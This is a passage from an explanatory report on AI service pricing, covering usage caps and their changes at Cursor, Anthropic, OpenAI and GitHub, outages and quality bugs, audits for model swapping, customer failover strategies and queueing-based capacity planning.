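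### Cursor and Claude Code in 2025

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, ran into the problem early because it buys much of its model use from other companies. Its $20 Pro plan had included 500 requests a month, or 4 cents each, with requests to Anthropic's Sonnet models counting double. Cursor's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), *Cursor*, was that newer models could spend more tokens per request on longer tasks, and that the hardest requests cost about ten times as much as simple ones. If a simple request costs 4 cents and a hard one costs 40, $20 covers 500 simple requests or 50 hard ones.

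Cursor therefore switched its Pro plan from request limits to "compute limits" on 16 June 2025. According to Cursor's *Clarifying June 16 Pro Changes*, subscribers now got at least $20 of model use per month at list prices. Many didn't understand the change until they received a bill. In early July Cursor apologized and offered full refunds for unexpected charges since the switch. The new plan also left Cursor little room for profit, because a reseller that provides $20 of use for $20 earns money only if it buys at a discount or customers leave some of their allowance unused.

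Anthropic was selling its own model, so it could keep the flat fee and tighten the cap. Its subscribers already had an allowance that reset every five hours. In July 2025 Anthropic told them by email that it would add a weekly limit from 28 August. *Claude Code weekly rate limits* reproduces the email. Anthropic said that some people were sharing accounts, reselling access or running Claude Code, its coding agent, around the clock, and that this was "impacting system capacity for all". It expected the change to affect fewer than 5% of users.

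Anthropic set one weekly cap across all models and a separate one for Claude Opus 4, then its most expensive model. It estimated that subscribers could use the cheaper Sonnet 4 for 40 to 80 hours a week, depending on the project, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic will set new weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers starting August*. A week has 168 hours, so someone who had kept one agent running nonstop would have lost at least half of that time. VentureBeat reported that many developers accused Anthropic of punishing everyone for the actions of a few.

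### Copilot and Codex in 2026

OpenAI at first tried to soften its limits. Writing for the company in February 2026, Cohen (2026) said in *Beyond rate limits* that limits smooth demand and keep access fair, but a hard stop frustrates people in the middle of useful work. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could now buy credits to keep working past the limit.

GitHub went further and stopped billing by the request. Its coding assistant, Copilot, had given subscribers a monthly number of premium requests, so a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the user the same. GitHub (2026) said it had absorbed much of the rising cost and that this model was "no longer sustainable". From 1 June 2026 it charged for input, cached input and output tokens at each model's list prices. Subscription fees stayed the same and now came with equal credit, so the $10 plan included $10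 and the $39 plan included $39. Simple code completions remained free. In the weeks before the switch, GitHub tightened limits on individual plans and stopped letting companies sign up for Copilot Business by themselves. It described these as temporary measures for reliability.

GitHub stopped letting subscribers who ran out of premium requests continue with a cheaper model. It also let companies pool their employees' credits. Under separate allowances, whatever a light user left unused helped to pay for heavy users elsewhere. With a pool, a heavy user in the same company can spend it.

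OpenAI's Codex changed most visibly. Subscribers had both a five-hour allowance and a weekly one. OpenAI temporarily lifted the five-hour cap on 12 July, then restored it on 25 August for the $20 Plus plan but not for the $100 and $200 plans. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex and ChatGPT, gave two reasons for restoring it, which Mendes quotes in full in *OpenAI restores 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus users*. He said the cap helped to "smoothen the load on our compute", which let OpenAI keep the weekly allowance generous, and that without it newer users were accidentally using up a whole week's allowance at once.

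Simple arithmetic supports the first reason. A provider needs enough machines for its busiest hours, and a weekly cap doesn't spread use over the week. If a five-hour window allows a tenth of the weekly allowance, subscribers' maximum combined demand in that window is a tenth of what it would be if only the weekly cap applied. The forum thread supports the second reason. A Plus user there complained of being locked out for almost a week after one normal session and suspected a fault. OpenAI's staff investigated and found that the weekly allowance was used up.

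### What $14,000 of use means

In June 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis found that a $200 ChatGPT plan could provide up to $14,000 worth of use a month, and Claude's $200 plan about $8,000. The usual guess had been around $2,000. *The Subsidized AGI Economy* (Cuofano, 2026) reports that the firm bought one of each company's subscriptions, ran long coding tasks until it hit the weekly limits, and calculated what that use would have cost at list prices. Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'* put these amounts at about 70 and 40 times the subscription fee.

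The $14,000 figure is based on list prices, and the tech site tbreak cautioned that OpenAI wasn't spending that much on each heavy subscriber. SemiAnalysis' model assumed that the provider keeps 75% of the list price as margin, which would put the cost of a fully used plan at $3,500 for OpenAI and $2,000 for Anthropic. Rolfes estimates that a leading model costs $6 to $8 per million output tokens to serve, against a list price of $25 for Claude Opus 4.8, which gives a similar margin. Both are outsiders' estimates.

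The share of the allowance at which a plan stops making money is then:

break-even use = monthly fee ÷ (full allowance at list prices × cost as a share of list price)

| Plan | Monthly fee | Full allowance at list prices | Estimated cost of full use | Break-even use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Pro 20x | $200 | $14,000 | $3,500 | 5.7% |
| Claude Max 20x | $200 | $8,000 | $2,000 | 10% |
| ChatGPT Pro 5x | $100 | $3,500 | $875 | 11.4% |
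| Claude Max 5x | $100 | $2,000 | $500 | 20% |

The last two rows assume that the $100 plans allowed a quarter as much usage as the $200 plans, as their names imply. The results match the break-even points of 11.4% and about 20% that TechSpot reported from SemiAnalysis.

The provider's cost also depends on when people use the plan. An agent that runs at night on an otherwise idle machine costs the provider little more than electricity. If the agent runs at a busy hour and displaces a customer who pays by the token, the provider loses the full list price that customer would have paid.

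The test measured the most usage a plan permits, and few people use that much. The weekly caps of 2025 were expected to affect fewer than 5% of Anthropic's users. Profit depends far more on average use, which neither company publishes. The test result is better evidence of heavy users' incentives. When $200 buys usage that would otherwise cost thousands of dollars, people have good reason to move their work from the metered interface to a subscription, or to resell access, which Anthropic had complained about a year earlier.

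SemiAnalysis returned to the question in October with *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* (Megalaa, Kan and Patel, 2026). Megalaa, Kan and Patel ran prompts designed to use mostly one type of token, such as cache reads or output, and measured how far the provider's usage meter moved. They found that the meters weight models and token types differently from the price list, so the same plan is worth different amounts to different users. A figure such as $14,000 applies only to one plan, model and kind of work, and only until the provider changes the limits.

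They also estimate that subscriptions bring in about 10% of Anthropic's revenue but can take up more than 40% of its computing for serving customers. By that estimate, Anthropic earns about a sixth as much per unit of computing from subscribers as from other customers. If its margin on those other customers is really 75%, serving subscribers would cost about one and a half times what they pay. This result rests on two rough estimates, but it suggests that there are enough heavy users to matter. Megalaa and colleagues think the plans can still make sense as a way to win customers.

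### Limits that keep moving

Competition for those customers is one reason the limits kept changing in both directions. Anthropic introduced peak-hour caps in the spring, then raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% from 13 May. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026), the increase was to end on 19 August, but it lasted into September. The company then announced that it was "permanently raising" the standard limits by 25% from 14 September. It acknowledged in the notice that this was a 17% cut from what users had at the time. An allowance of 100 had gone up to 150 and would now fall to 125. The blogger Reece (2026) had to read the notice several times to see that it was bad news.

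OpenAI stopped selling its $200 plan on 10 September, when demand for GPT-6 Astra surged. *ChatGPT's $200 Pro plan is finally coming back* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that the plan would return on 30 September with about half the previous allowance, measured at list prices. OpenAI argued that its cheaper new models would make up for this. At its developer conference, the company added a $500 plan and said existing $200 subscribers would also lose half their allowance at the end of October (Constantin, 2026, *'A new renaissance of creativity'*). After complaints, OpenAI dropped that cut on 29 October and announced that it was doubling the limits on all three of its Pro plans. Sottiaux's message, quoted in *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits* (McNeal, 2026), also told $200 subscribers that their usage would "stay the same", so for them the doubling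 apparently only cancelled the halving. A day later, *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Anthropic had removed the five-hour cap for verified subscribers to its own $200 plan but left the weekly limits unchanged.

Customers complain less about the size of the limits than about not being able to plan around them. The AI Downside's *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (2026) collected a week of comments from August. One person said they had saved 80% of a weekly allowance, then lost the benefit when an unexpected reset refilled it. Another had hit a limit at 4 a.m., when demand should have been low. Some suspected that the irregular resets were designed to be habit-forming, though the article offers no proof. Others called the $20 plan's value "insane" and saw the resets as gifts. OpenAI had already responded to part of the complaint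 in June by letting users save a reset for later, as VeitB (2026) announced in *Flexible Rate Limit Resets for Codex (bank rate limit resets)*.

Caps are justified because a few people's agents could otherwise slow the service for everyone. But providers can protect capacity without keeping the size of the allowance secret, and OpenAI and Anthropic generally show subscribers a percentage rather than a number of tokens. In November OpenAI told Codex users that it had been undercounting how much of their allowance some requests used, and that they would now reach their limits sooner. The email gave no figures, according to Gupta (2026), in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box*, so users could not work out how much they had lost. If the allowance is vague, a provider can reduce it when machines are short, and subscribers cannot know how much usage to expect.

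Metering makes the terms clearer, but some users complain that their allowances run out too quickly. TokenPlans' *The allowance wall* (2026), which reviewed user forums in early October, found the most talk of cancelling among subscribers who spend a dollar allowance at list prices on expensive models. One Copilot user said two requests had used up a month's credit, and a Cursor customer paying $200 a month said one small task had used about a fifth of the quota.

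OpenAI moved partway towards metering at the end of the year. From December, ChatGPT and Codex share an allowance, which OpenAI measures in tokens instead of messages. Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users*, notes that quick everyday chat does not count towards it. A long coding session can leave a subscriber with less of the allowance for research in ChatGPT. OpenAI had not disclosed the size of the allowance.

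### Companies question the bill

Businesses that pay by the token have no flat fee to limit their bills. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget within months, and an investment fund gave five employees metered Claude accounts that each cost more than $1,000 a day, according to Palazzolo's *Rising AI Costs Are Becoming a Problem For Even Investors*. A consultant told Axios that an unnamed client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month, but this account is second-hand.

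By June 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman had called the worry about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*. The same article cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* (Morales, 2026) reported that month that some firms were turning to Chinese and open models to stretch their budgets.

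Whether a cheaper model saves money depends on what happens when it fails. Rolfes compares Claude Opus 4.8 with Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 on a task with 60,000 input and 12,000 output tokens. An attempt costs 60 cents with Opus and 13 cents with Muse Spark. He then adds $17 for every failure, about ten minutes of an employee's time:

cost per finished task = (cost per attempt + failure cost × failure rate) ÷ success rate

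Assuming Opus succeeds on 90% of tasks and Muse Spark on 75%, a finished task costs $2.56 with Opus and $5.83 with Muse Spark. The result depends on those assumed rates. If Muse Spark succeeded 87.6% of the time, the two would cost the same. Even at 75%, Muse Spark is cheaper overall when a failure costs less than $2.24, as it might in drafting or internal search. A company can therefore save money by moving such work to a cheaper model and keeping the expensive one for tasks where mistakes are costly, but it first has to measure success rates on its own work.

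The backlash may also matter less to providers than headlines implied. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis estimated that the top tenth of customers brought in most of the revenue from metered use and were very unlikely to cut back that year. Meta was spending at least $50,000 a year per employee at list prices, yet by the same estimate it accounted for only 3% to 5% of Anthropic's business. Many smaller customers could switch to cheaper models without much effect on total revenue.

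## 2024 to 2026: outages and unannounced losses of quality

The more work companies move to hosted models, the more an outage costs them. Providers report their reliability as availability, the share of a period in which the service worked:

availability = 1 − (minutes of downtime ÷ minutes in the period)

Over 30 days, 99.9% availability allows 43 minutes of downtime, 99.5% allows 3.6 hours and 99% allows 7.2 hours.

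Most outages of these services are partial, so a service's reported availability depends on how the provider counts them. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) covers the outage records of eight services from OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI up to August 2024. It counts a minute of partial outage as 0.3 minutes for every service, which is OpenAI's own rule. For ChatGPT, this reduced 5,185 minutes of outage over a year and a half to 2,744, giving an availability of 99.66%. Counting every minute in full would have given 99.36%.

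The methods of counting downtime give very different results for a Claude incident on 16 June 2026. According to IsDown's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026), about 10% of requests to the affected models failed over 117 minutes. The incident counts as 117 minutes of downtime if every affected minute counts in full, 35 under OpenAI's rule, and 12 if each minute is weighted by the share of requests that failed.

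Answers that arrive late, stop early or are worse than usual also don't lower measured availability, because the server records them as successes. OpenAI (2026) later explained that a fault on 2 June 2026 had slowed responses for developers, including those paying extra for priority, and wrongly rejected Codex requests with the error code for too many requests. Because that code normally indicates a customer's error, a provider that excludes such errors from its availability figure could exclude those rejections too.

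### When machines run short

A lack of GPUs caused ChatGPT's "at capacity" notices in 2022. Later shortages are harder to document because providers seldom explain their failures. Chu and colleagues found a published postmortem (an account of what went wrong) for only 6% of incidents.

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) studied 156 serious incidents on Microsoft's serving platform from April to June 2025. In one of them, a burst of traffic hit models for images and reasoning. The components that prepare images for the model filled up, memory for KV caches ran short, and some customers' unusually high sampling settings added to the load. Requests timed out or returned errors.

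The engineers ended the overload partly by refusing requests. They capped the number of requests and tokens that could wait, and set limits on individual customers. They also adjusted the batches and the number of model copies. The paper says availability stabilized, but doesn't say what share of requests failed or how long the repair took.

Exhausted resources caused about 27 of the 156 incidents in the whole sample, or one in six, and timeouts caused about 38. In some of the timeouts, the customer-facing software stopped waiting for a long request while the servers behind it went on to complete the answer. The customer received an error even though Microsoft had paid for the computing. Streaming the output kept such connections open. For one customer, timeout errors fell from 2.72% of requests in February 2025 to 0.47% in March.

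### OpenAI's outage of December 2024

A failure in the software that manages machines can stop a service that has plenty of GPUs. OpenAI runs its products on hundreds of clusters of machines managed by Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many computers. In each cluster, a control plane administers the machines, and a data plane does the customers' work, including inference.

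On 11 December 2024 OpenAI added a new monitoring service to all its clusters, as part of an effort to make them more reliable. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) describes what followed, in Pacific time:

1. The rollout began at 2:51 p.m. The new service made every machine send the control plane queries that became more expensive as the cluster grew. In the largest clusters, thousands of machines did this at once, and their control planes failed. A trial on a test cluster had shown no problem.
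2. Programs in a cluster find one another through an address directory that depends on the control plane. Each machine kept copies of recent addresses, which hid the damage for up to 20 minutes while the rollout continued.
3. Alerts went off at 3:13. Customers noticed the first problems at 3:16, and by then the engineers had found the cause.
4. The rollout reached the last clusters at 3:20, and the outage was at its worst at 3:40.

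The engineers only had to remove the new service, but they needed the overloaded control planes to do it. They shrank clusters, blocked some administrative traffic and added control-plane servers until they regained access. The diagnosis had taken three minutes, but the repair took over four hours, with the first cluster recovering at 4:36 and the last at 7:38. Every OpenAI product was badly degraded or unavailable for part of that time. OpenAI did not publish the share of requests that failed.

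A full outage of 4 hours and 22 minutes reduces a month's availability to 99.4%. Adding GPUs to the same clusters would not have prevented OpenAI's outage and might have made it worse, because the load on the control planes grew with cluster size. OpenAI instead promised slower rollouts, a way to access the control planes in an emergency, and a data plane that could run longer without them.

### Anthropic's three bugs of 2025

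In August and early September 2025, Claude stayed online but gave some users bad answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes these to three separate bugs in how the company served its models. Anthropic ran Claude on chips from NVIDIA, Google and Amazon, so a fault could affect some customers but not others using the same model.

The longest-lasting bug was in routing. From 5 August, it sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different context length. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but the share began to rise on 29 August and peaked at 16%. Anthropic fixed the routing on its own service on 4 September. According to the timeline in FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues* (2025), the fix was not complete until 16 September on Google's Vertex AI and 18 September on Amazon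 Bedrock.

Another bug was a configuration error. The third came from a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. Before choosing a token, a server can narrow the options to the few most likely ones. The compiler bug made a faster, approximate method of doing this malfunction on Google's chips. Anthropic stopped using that method for Claude Haiku 3.5 in early September and for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September.

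On 9 September, Willison (2025) noted in *Anthropic status* that Anthropic had also reported a problem that affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours. By then the routing bug was five weeks old. OpenAI's alerts had gone off within minutes in 2024 because failing programs produce errors, but most monitoring tools cannot distinguish a poor answer from a normal one. Anthropic had found all the causes by 12 September and closed the incident on the 17th, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

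Microsoft had the same difficulty. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined the company's incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. People rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services and 13.7% in other cloud services. The AI incidents also took about 70% longer to bring under control. Part of the gap is due to the age of the AI services, nearly half of which were still in development or preview.

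Of the serious incidents that Chen, Yan and colleagues analysed in depth, 14.5% involved invalid output, meaning poor answers or malfunctioning content filters. The causes were hard to trace from the symptoms. Gibberish, for example, could come from a worn-out GPU, a wrong setting or a bug in the code.

### A shared supplier, and the overlap of 3 September 2026

Providers rent machines and network services from other companies, so a fault at a supplier can disrupt their services. On 28 August 2026, Anthropic attributed trouble with Claude Code on the web and Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, to "an issue with an upstream cloud provider", according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*.

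Six days later, on 3 September, ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok all had problems within a few hours. Anthropic logged errors in its smaller Sonnet 5 model from 12:37 to 12:56 UTC and in its Fable, Mythos and Opus models from 13:26 to 16:16. OpenAI logged errors in ChatGPT and Codex from 14:58 to 16:55. The two companies' incidents overlapped for 78 minutes.

Many reports blamed a Microsoft data-centre region in the eastern United States. Notebookcheck looked at Microsoft's incident history the next day and found no entry for that region. OpenAI and Anthropic gave no cause in their notices. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026) lists other theories, including a fault at the network company Cloudflare and a rush of users from one failing service to the next.

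In the official logs, Claude's main incident began an hour and a half before ChatGPT's, so a rush of users from ChatGPT is unlikely to have started it. But the logs are an imprecise record of the order of events, because complaints on Downdetector, a site that collects user reports, rose before the official entries appeared.

The overlap may also have been a coincidence. If two services fail independently, the expected number of overlaps is:

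overlaps per day = incidents per day at A × incidents per day at B × (average length at A + average length at B, in days)

OpenAI logged 19 incidents in August, and Anthropic logged at least 18 in the first 24 days of the month. If each lasted 90 minutes, incidents at the two companies would overlap by chance about every two and a half weeks. A third service failing at the same time is rarer, but chance remains a plausible explanation until one of the companies names a cause.

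### How often services fail

In the records up to August 2024, the median incident took 1.3 hours to resolve for ChatGPT and 0.9 hours for Claude. At all three companies, over 90% of incidents were resolved within ten hours. New incidents typically began about two days apart for both chatbots. Failures peaked between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. Pacific time, and at OpenAI and Anthropic they were more common on weekdays. Use is heaviest at those times, but engineers also make most of their changes then, so the pattern alone doesn't show that load caused the failures.

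The table compares Chu and colleagues' averages with the figures that Notebookcheck recorded from the companies' status pages on 4 September 2026.

| Service | Average availability to August 2024 | Availability over 90 days to September 2026 | Hours lost in those 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.66% | 99.64% | 7.8 |
| OpenAI's interface for developers | 99.82% | 99.94% | 1.3 |
| Claude's website and app | 99.84% | 99.40% | 13.0 |
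| Anthropic's interface for developers | 99.92% | 99.50% | 10.8 |

ChatGPT was about as reliable as before, and downtime on OpenAI's service for developers fell to a third of its earlier level. Downtime rose to nearly four times its earlier level on Claude's website and app, and to six times on Anthropic's service for developers. The trend at each company is easier to trust than a comparison between them, because each decides for itself what counts as an outage.

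User reports also point to a worse record for Claude. The network-testing company Ookla counted the days on which complaints about a service exceeded ten times their usual level. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* (2026) reports that four large AI apps had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51.

Anthropic reported at least 18 incidents in the first 24 days of August 2026. Its status page (2026) lists 15 from 12 to 24 August, and copies of its earlier notices show one each on 3, 4 and 5 August. This is close to the "around twenty" counted by The AI Downside's *Claude Keeps Going Down, and Anthropic's Own Status Page Says So* (2026). The incidents varied greatly in importance. One concerned the status page itself, and two were login problems that lasted six and eight minutes. The 5 August incident,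 labelled "minor", lasted just over seven hours, according to Pulsetic's *Degraded performance of multiple models* (2026).

Uptime percentages can leave out much of the time affected by incidents. The same page listed incidents from 12 to 24 August that lasted about 21 hours in total, excluding the one about the status page. But it put the availability of Claude's website and app at 99.36% over 90 days, equivalent to only 13.8 hours of downtime, because many incidents affected only some models, products or requests. On 4 September, OpenAI's page listed Codex availability as 100%, although OpenAI had logged two hours of errors in four Codex components the day before.

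Long incidents continued into the autumn. On 25 November, ChatGPT users saw higher error rates than usual for 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026).

### Do providers quietly serve weaker models?

When answers get worse, some users suspect that the provider has switched them to a cheaper model. Providers do have a financial incentive to do this. If serving GPT-6 Sol costs a fifth as much as serving GPT-6 Astra, in line with their prices, secretly sending 20% of Astra's traffic to Sol would cut the total cost of serving Astra's users by 16%.

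In its 2025 account, Anthropic denied that it ever reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". Willison quotes the statement in *Anthropic*. In 2026 the company added that it never intentionally degrades its models. Outsiders cannot verify these statements directly, but they can test the service.

The simplest audit gives a model the same set of questions at different times and compares the pass rates. A common rule of thumb gives the number of tests needed for an 80% chance of noticing a real drop:

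tests in each period ≈ 16 × pass rate × (1 − pass rate) ÷ (drop in pass rate)²

Suppose the proper model passes 80% of the tests and the degraded one 60%.

| Share of requests degraded | Drop in average pass rate | Tests needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 points | 64 |
| 16% | 3.2 points | 2,500 |
| 0.8% | 0.16 points | 1,000,000 |

A customer could easily catch a complete swap. Detecting Anthropic's routing bug at its worst would have taken 2,500 tests in each of the two periods, or $250 per period at 10 cents a test. Detecting it at its original level would have taken a million tests per period, or $100,000. A provider that made the swap on only a small, changing share of requests would therefore be very hard to catch this way.

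Auditors who find a drop in quality still can't tell whether it came from a deliberate swap or a bug. They can compare a hosted open model's answers with those of an unmodified copy they run themselves, but they can't do this with a closed model because only the provider has the original.

Anthropic's troubles in spring 2026 show how easily the two can look alike. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints to three changes in the coding agent:

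| Change | Purpose | What went wrong | Time until Anthropic reversed or fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, 4 March | Shorter waits | Users noticed weaker answers | 34 days |
| Deleting old reasoning after an hour's break, 26 March | Cheaper, faster return to a session | The deletion repeated on every later turn | 15 days |
| An instruction to write briefly, 16 April | Fewer output tokens | Scores on one test fell by 3% | 4 days |

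The bug in the second change probably raised costs, because each deletion altered the conversation and made its cache useless. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Of the changes, this one looked most like a secret attempt to save money, since Claude seemed to forget why it had done things.

Anthropic made the first change deliberately, choosing a setting that used less computing per request and gave slightly weaker results in its own tests. It says it did so because long reasoning made the program seem frozen, and because users' allowances would last longer. It announced the change inside the product and let users switch back, but most kept the default, and for them the effect was much the same as using a somewhat weaker model.

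All three problems affected Claude Code and related products but not Anthropic's API, so testing the model directly would have missed them. Anthropic's own tests at first failed to reproduce the decline in quality. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes one user's audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions, which did show it.

The documented cases suggest that quality fell because of bugs and poorly judged product changes, not because providers were secretly substituting models. However, these cases come from the companies' own accounts, and a provider that secretly swapped models would have no reason to disclose it. Providers do replace models openly, as DeepSeek did when it rerouted V4 Pro requests to V4.1 Flash.

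### What customers can do

Retrying a failed request is the cheapest defence, provided the customer's program waits longer after each failure and eventually stops. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026), a study of 150 incidents in systems built around AI models, describes a program that did neither and ran up $2,400 in charges by retrying over a weekend after a tool returned badly formed data. Subscribers can also lose part of their allowance to failed requests. One Claude user complained in August 2026 that requests answered only with "server is busy" had used up 23% of a five-hour limit, though such reports are hard to verify.

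A slow service can do as much damage as an outage, because each waiting request ties up the customer's system. In eight of the ten timeout incidents in the same study, one slow tool cut the whole system's output by 60% to 80% within minutes. Customers can limit this by giving up on requests that miss a set deadline.

Work that isn't urgent can wait in a queue until the service recovers. The queue itself costs little, but the customer needs spare room under the rate limit to clear it:

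time to catch up = length of outage × normal use ÷ (rate limit − normal use)

A customer who normally uses 80% of the limit needs 12 hours to catch up after a three-hour outage. At 50%, it takes three.

For urgent work, a customer can fall back on a smaller model from the same provider. The prompts usually need few changes, and the smaller model is cheaper. This works when the fault is confined to one model. Of the serious Microsoft incidents, 96% affected a single endpoint (the address through which customers reach a model). On 3 September, Claude's smaller Sonnet model kept working during the main incident. But several of the August incidents affected large and small Claude models at once, and a broken login system or control plane can take down everything a provider offers.

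The next step is failover, which means sending requests to a different provider. If failures were independent, the gain would be enormous:

share of time both are down = share A is down × share B is down

ChatGPT was down 0.36% of the time and Claude 0.60%. If their outages were independent, both would be down together 0.002% of the time, or less than three minutes in 90 days.

To keep a second provider ready, the customer has to adapt and test every prompt on both models, and repeat the tests when either model changes. An agent that switches providers halfway through a task also loses its cache. Sending an 80,000-token history to Claude Fable 5.2 for the first time costs 80 cents, whereas reading it from the cache costs less than 2 cents.

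OpenAI's limit on how fast traffic may grow can also delay the switch. A company that normally sends a tenth of its 10 million tokens per minute to OpenAI would need six increases of 50%, or about an hour and a half, to move the rest there, and many outages are over by then. A customer can avoid the delay by always splitting traffic evenly between the two providers, but then half of its work goes to its second-choice provider.

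Outages at different providers may not be independent either. Chu and colleagues saw no correlation between providers and recommended using one as a backup for another. But in their data, ChatGPT had an outage on 7 of the 29 days on which Claude had one, or 24%, compared with 11% of all days. Seven days is a small sample, and part of the difference arises because both services tend to fail on weekdays. Even so, that shared pattern makes a backup less useful, because it is more likely to fail when the customer needs it. Rival services may also rent from the same cloud company or use the same network provider, and users who leave a failing service add to the load on the others.

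The two incidents on 3 September overlapped for 78 minutes, nearly 30 times what would be expected in a whole quarter if the services failed independently, although many requests still succeeded during both. Customers can rarely tell in advance whether two services share a weak point, because providers seldom disclose which data centres and networks a product depends on.

A small open model on the customer's own machine avoids the shared suppliers, as Notebookcheck suggests, but gives weaker answers. Some of these models run on an ordinary computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. A company that needs more could rent an H100 as a standby, which would cost about $5,900 for 90 days at the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour. If the company used the GPU for nothing else and its main provider were down for 13 hours in that time, the standby would cost about $455 per hour of outage.

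## 2025 and 2026: how much spare capacity a service needs

Like customers who keep capacity on standby, but on a larger scale, providers need more machines than their average traffic would fill, because requests arrive unevenly, machines break and replacements take time to start.

### Why delay rises near full load

Suppose a server handles one request at a time, and each request takes two seconds on average. Even at half load, some requests arrive while the server is busy and have to wait. In the simplest model of a queue, with random, independent arrivals and randomly varying service times:

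mean time in the system = mean service time ÷ (1 − utilization)

A request takes four seconds on average at 50% utilization, 10 seconds at 80% and 40 seconds at 95%, or 2, 5 and 20 times the service time. The time rises steeply because a server can only clear a backlog with its spare capacity. Going from 90% to 95% utilization adds little work but halves the spare capacity, so the average time doubles.

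The wait also grows as service times and the gaps between arrivals become more variable. Variability here is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and in the simplest queue it is 1 for both. A standard approximation multiplies that queue's wait by the average of the two squared variabilities. If the standard deviation of service times were three times their mean, the factor would be (1 + 9) ÷ 2 = 5, and the average wait at 80% utilization would grow from 8 seconds to 40.

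### Square-root staffing

Large fleets can run closer to full load than small ones. If 50 requests arrive per second and each takes two seconds, they keep R = 100 servers busy on average. (For a language model, a "server" in this sense is one place in a batch.) The number needed at any moment varies by about the square root of R, because random highs and lows partly cancel out. This gives a rule called square-root staffing:

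servers needed ≈ R + multiple × √R

If the number of spare servers equals the square root of the load, a load that keeps 100 servers busy needs 10 extra, or 10%, while a load that keeps 10,000 busy needs 100 extra, or 1%. In the standard theory for large fleets, about 22% of requests then find every server busy. Doubling the number of spare servers cuts that to about 3%.

*The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (Sanabria, 2026) derives the right multiple from the cost of refusing a request, including the risk of losing the customer, and the cost of an idle place. If a refusal costs nine times as much as an idle place, the provider should have enough capacity 90% of the time, which requires a multiple of 1.28. If a refusal costs 99 times as much, the multiple is 2.33.

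Chen and colleagues found a similar economy of scale in simulated H100 fleets for business chat. Handling 16 times as many requests per second (400 instead of 25) took only 5.75 times as many GPUs (23 instead of 4). Each GPU handled about 6 requests per second when the fleet's total was 25, 14 when it was 100 and 17 when it was 400, so most of the gain came by 100 requests per second.

### How real traffic differs

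Square-root staffing assumes that the average rate is known and that requests arrive independently, but neither assumption holds well for language models. *BurstGPT* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2024) recorded 10.31 million requests over 213 days from a regional service with more than 3,000 users, built on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. Chat traffic followed the working day and fell at weekends, while requests from programs came in dense, irregular bursts. On average, more than 5% of ChatGPT chat requests failed. When replayed on one GPU, the recorded traffic caused longer delays than smoother traffic from an ordinary cloud service at the same average rate.

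Later datasets are also bursty, but how bursty depends on the use. In *ServeGen* (2025), people chatting with role-playing characters produced fairly even traffic, while traffic to a general-purpose model came in bursts, probably because programs submitted many requests at once. The square-root rule underestimates the spare capacity needed when requests arrive in groups. If each group has 25 requests that run at the same time, as an agent's subagents might, the random swings are five times as large. A load of 10,000 then needs 5% extra instead of 1%, and a load of 100 needs 50% instead of 10%.

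Average demand also changes over time. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) covers 6.12 billion requests to one hosting platform from April 2025 to April 2026. Daily requests rose until late summer and autumn, then declined. The median answer shrank from a few hundred tokens to fewer than 100, so a provider that planned by request count alone would have misjudged the capacity it needed. Over two months of DeepSeek traffic, the request rate stayed roughly level while the number of running copies of the model fell in line with the tokens processed.

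The platform hosted 9,174 models, and a machine loaded with one model can't immediately serve another, which reduces the advantage of size. At a multiple of 1, a single pool with a load of 10,000 needs 100 extra servers, but 100 separate pools with a load of 100 each need 1,000 extra servers in total. Operators can put several models with little traffic on the same GPUs, but they have to keep rearranging them. *Prism* (2025) examined four traces of services with many models, and even in the steadiest one the set of active models changed 54 times an hour on average.

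Spare machines are also not interchangeable, because each holds different caches. The router on this platform picks the few least busy copies of a model, then chooses the one likely to have most of the prompt in its cache. Nixon and colleagues found that a heavy user's requests stayed mostly on one machine in a quiet hour but spread over many machines in a busy hour. Several machines then stored the same conversation, which used up memory when it was scarce.

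### What headroom costs

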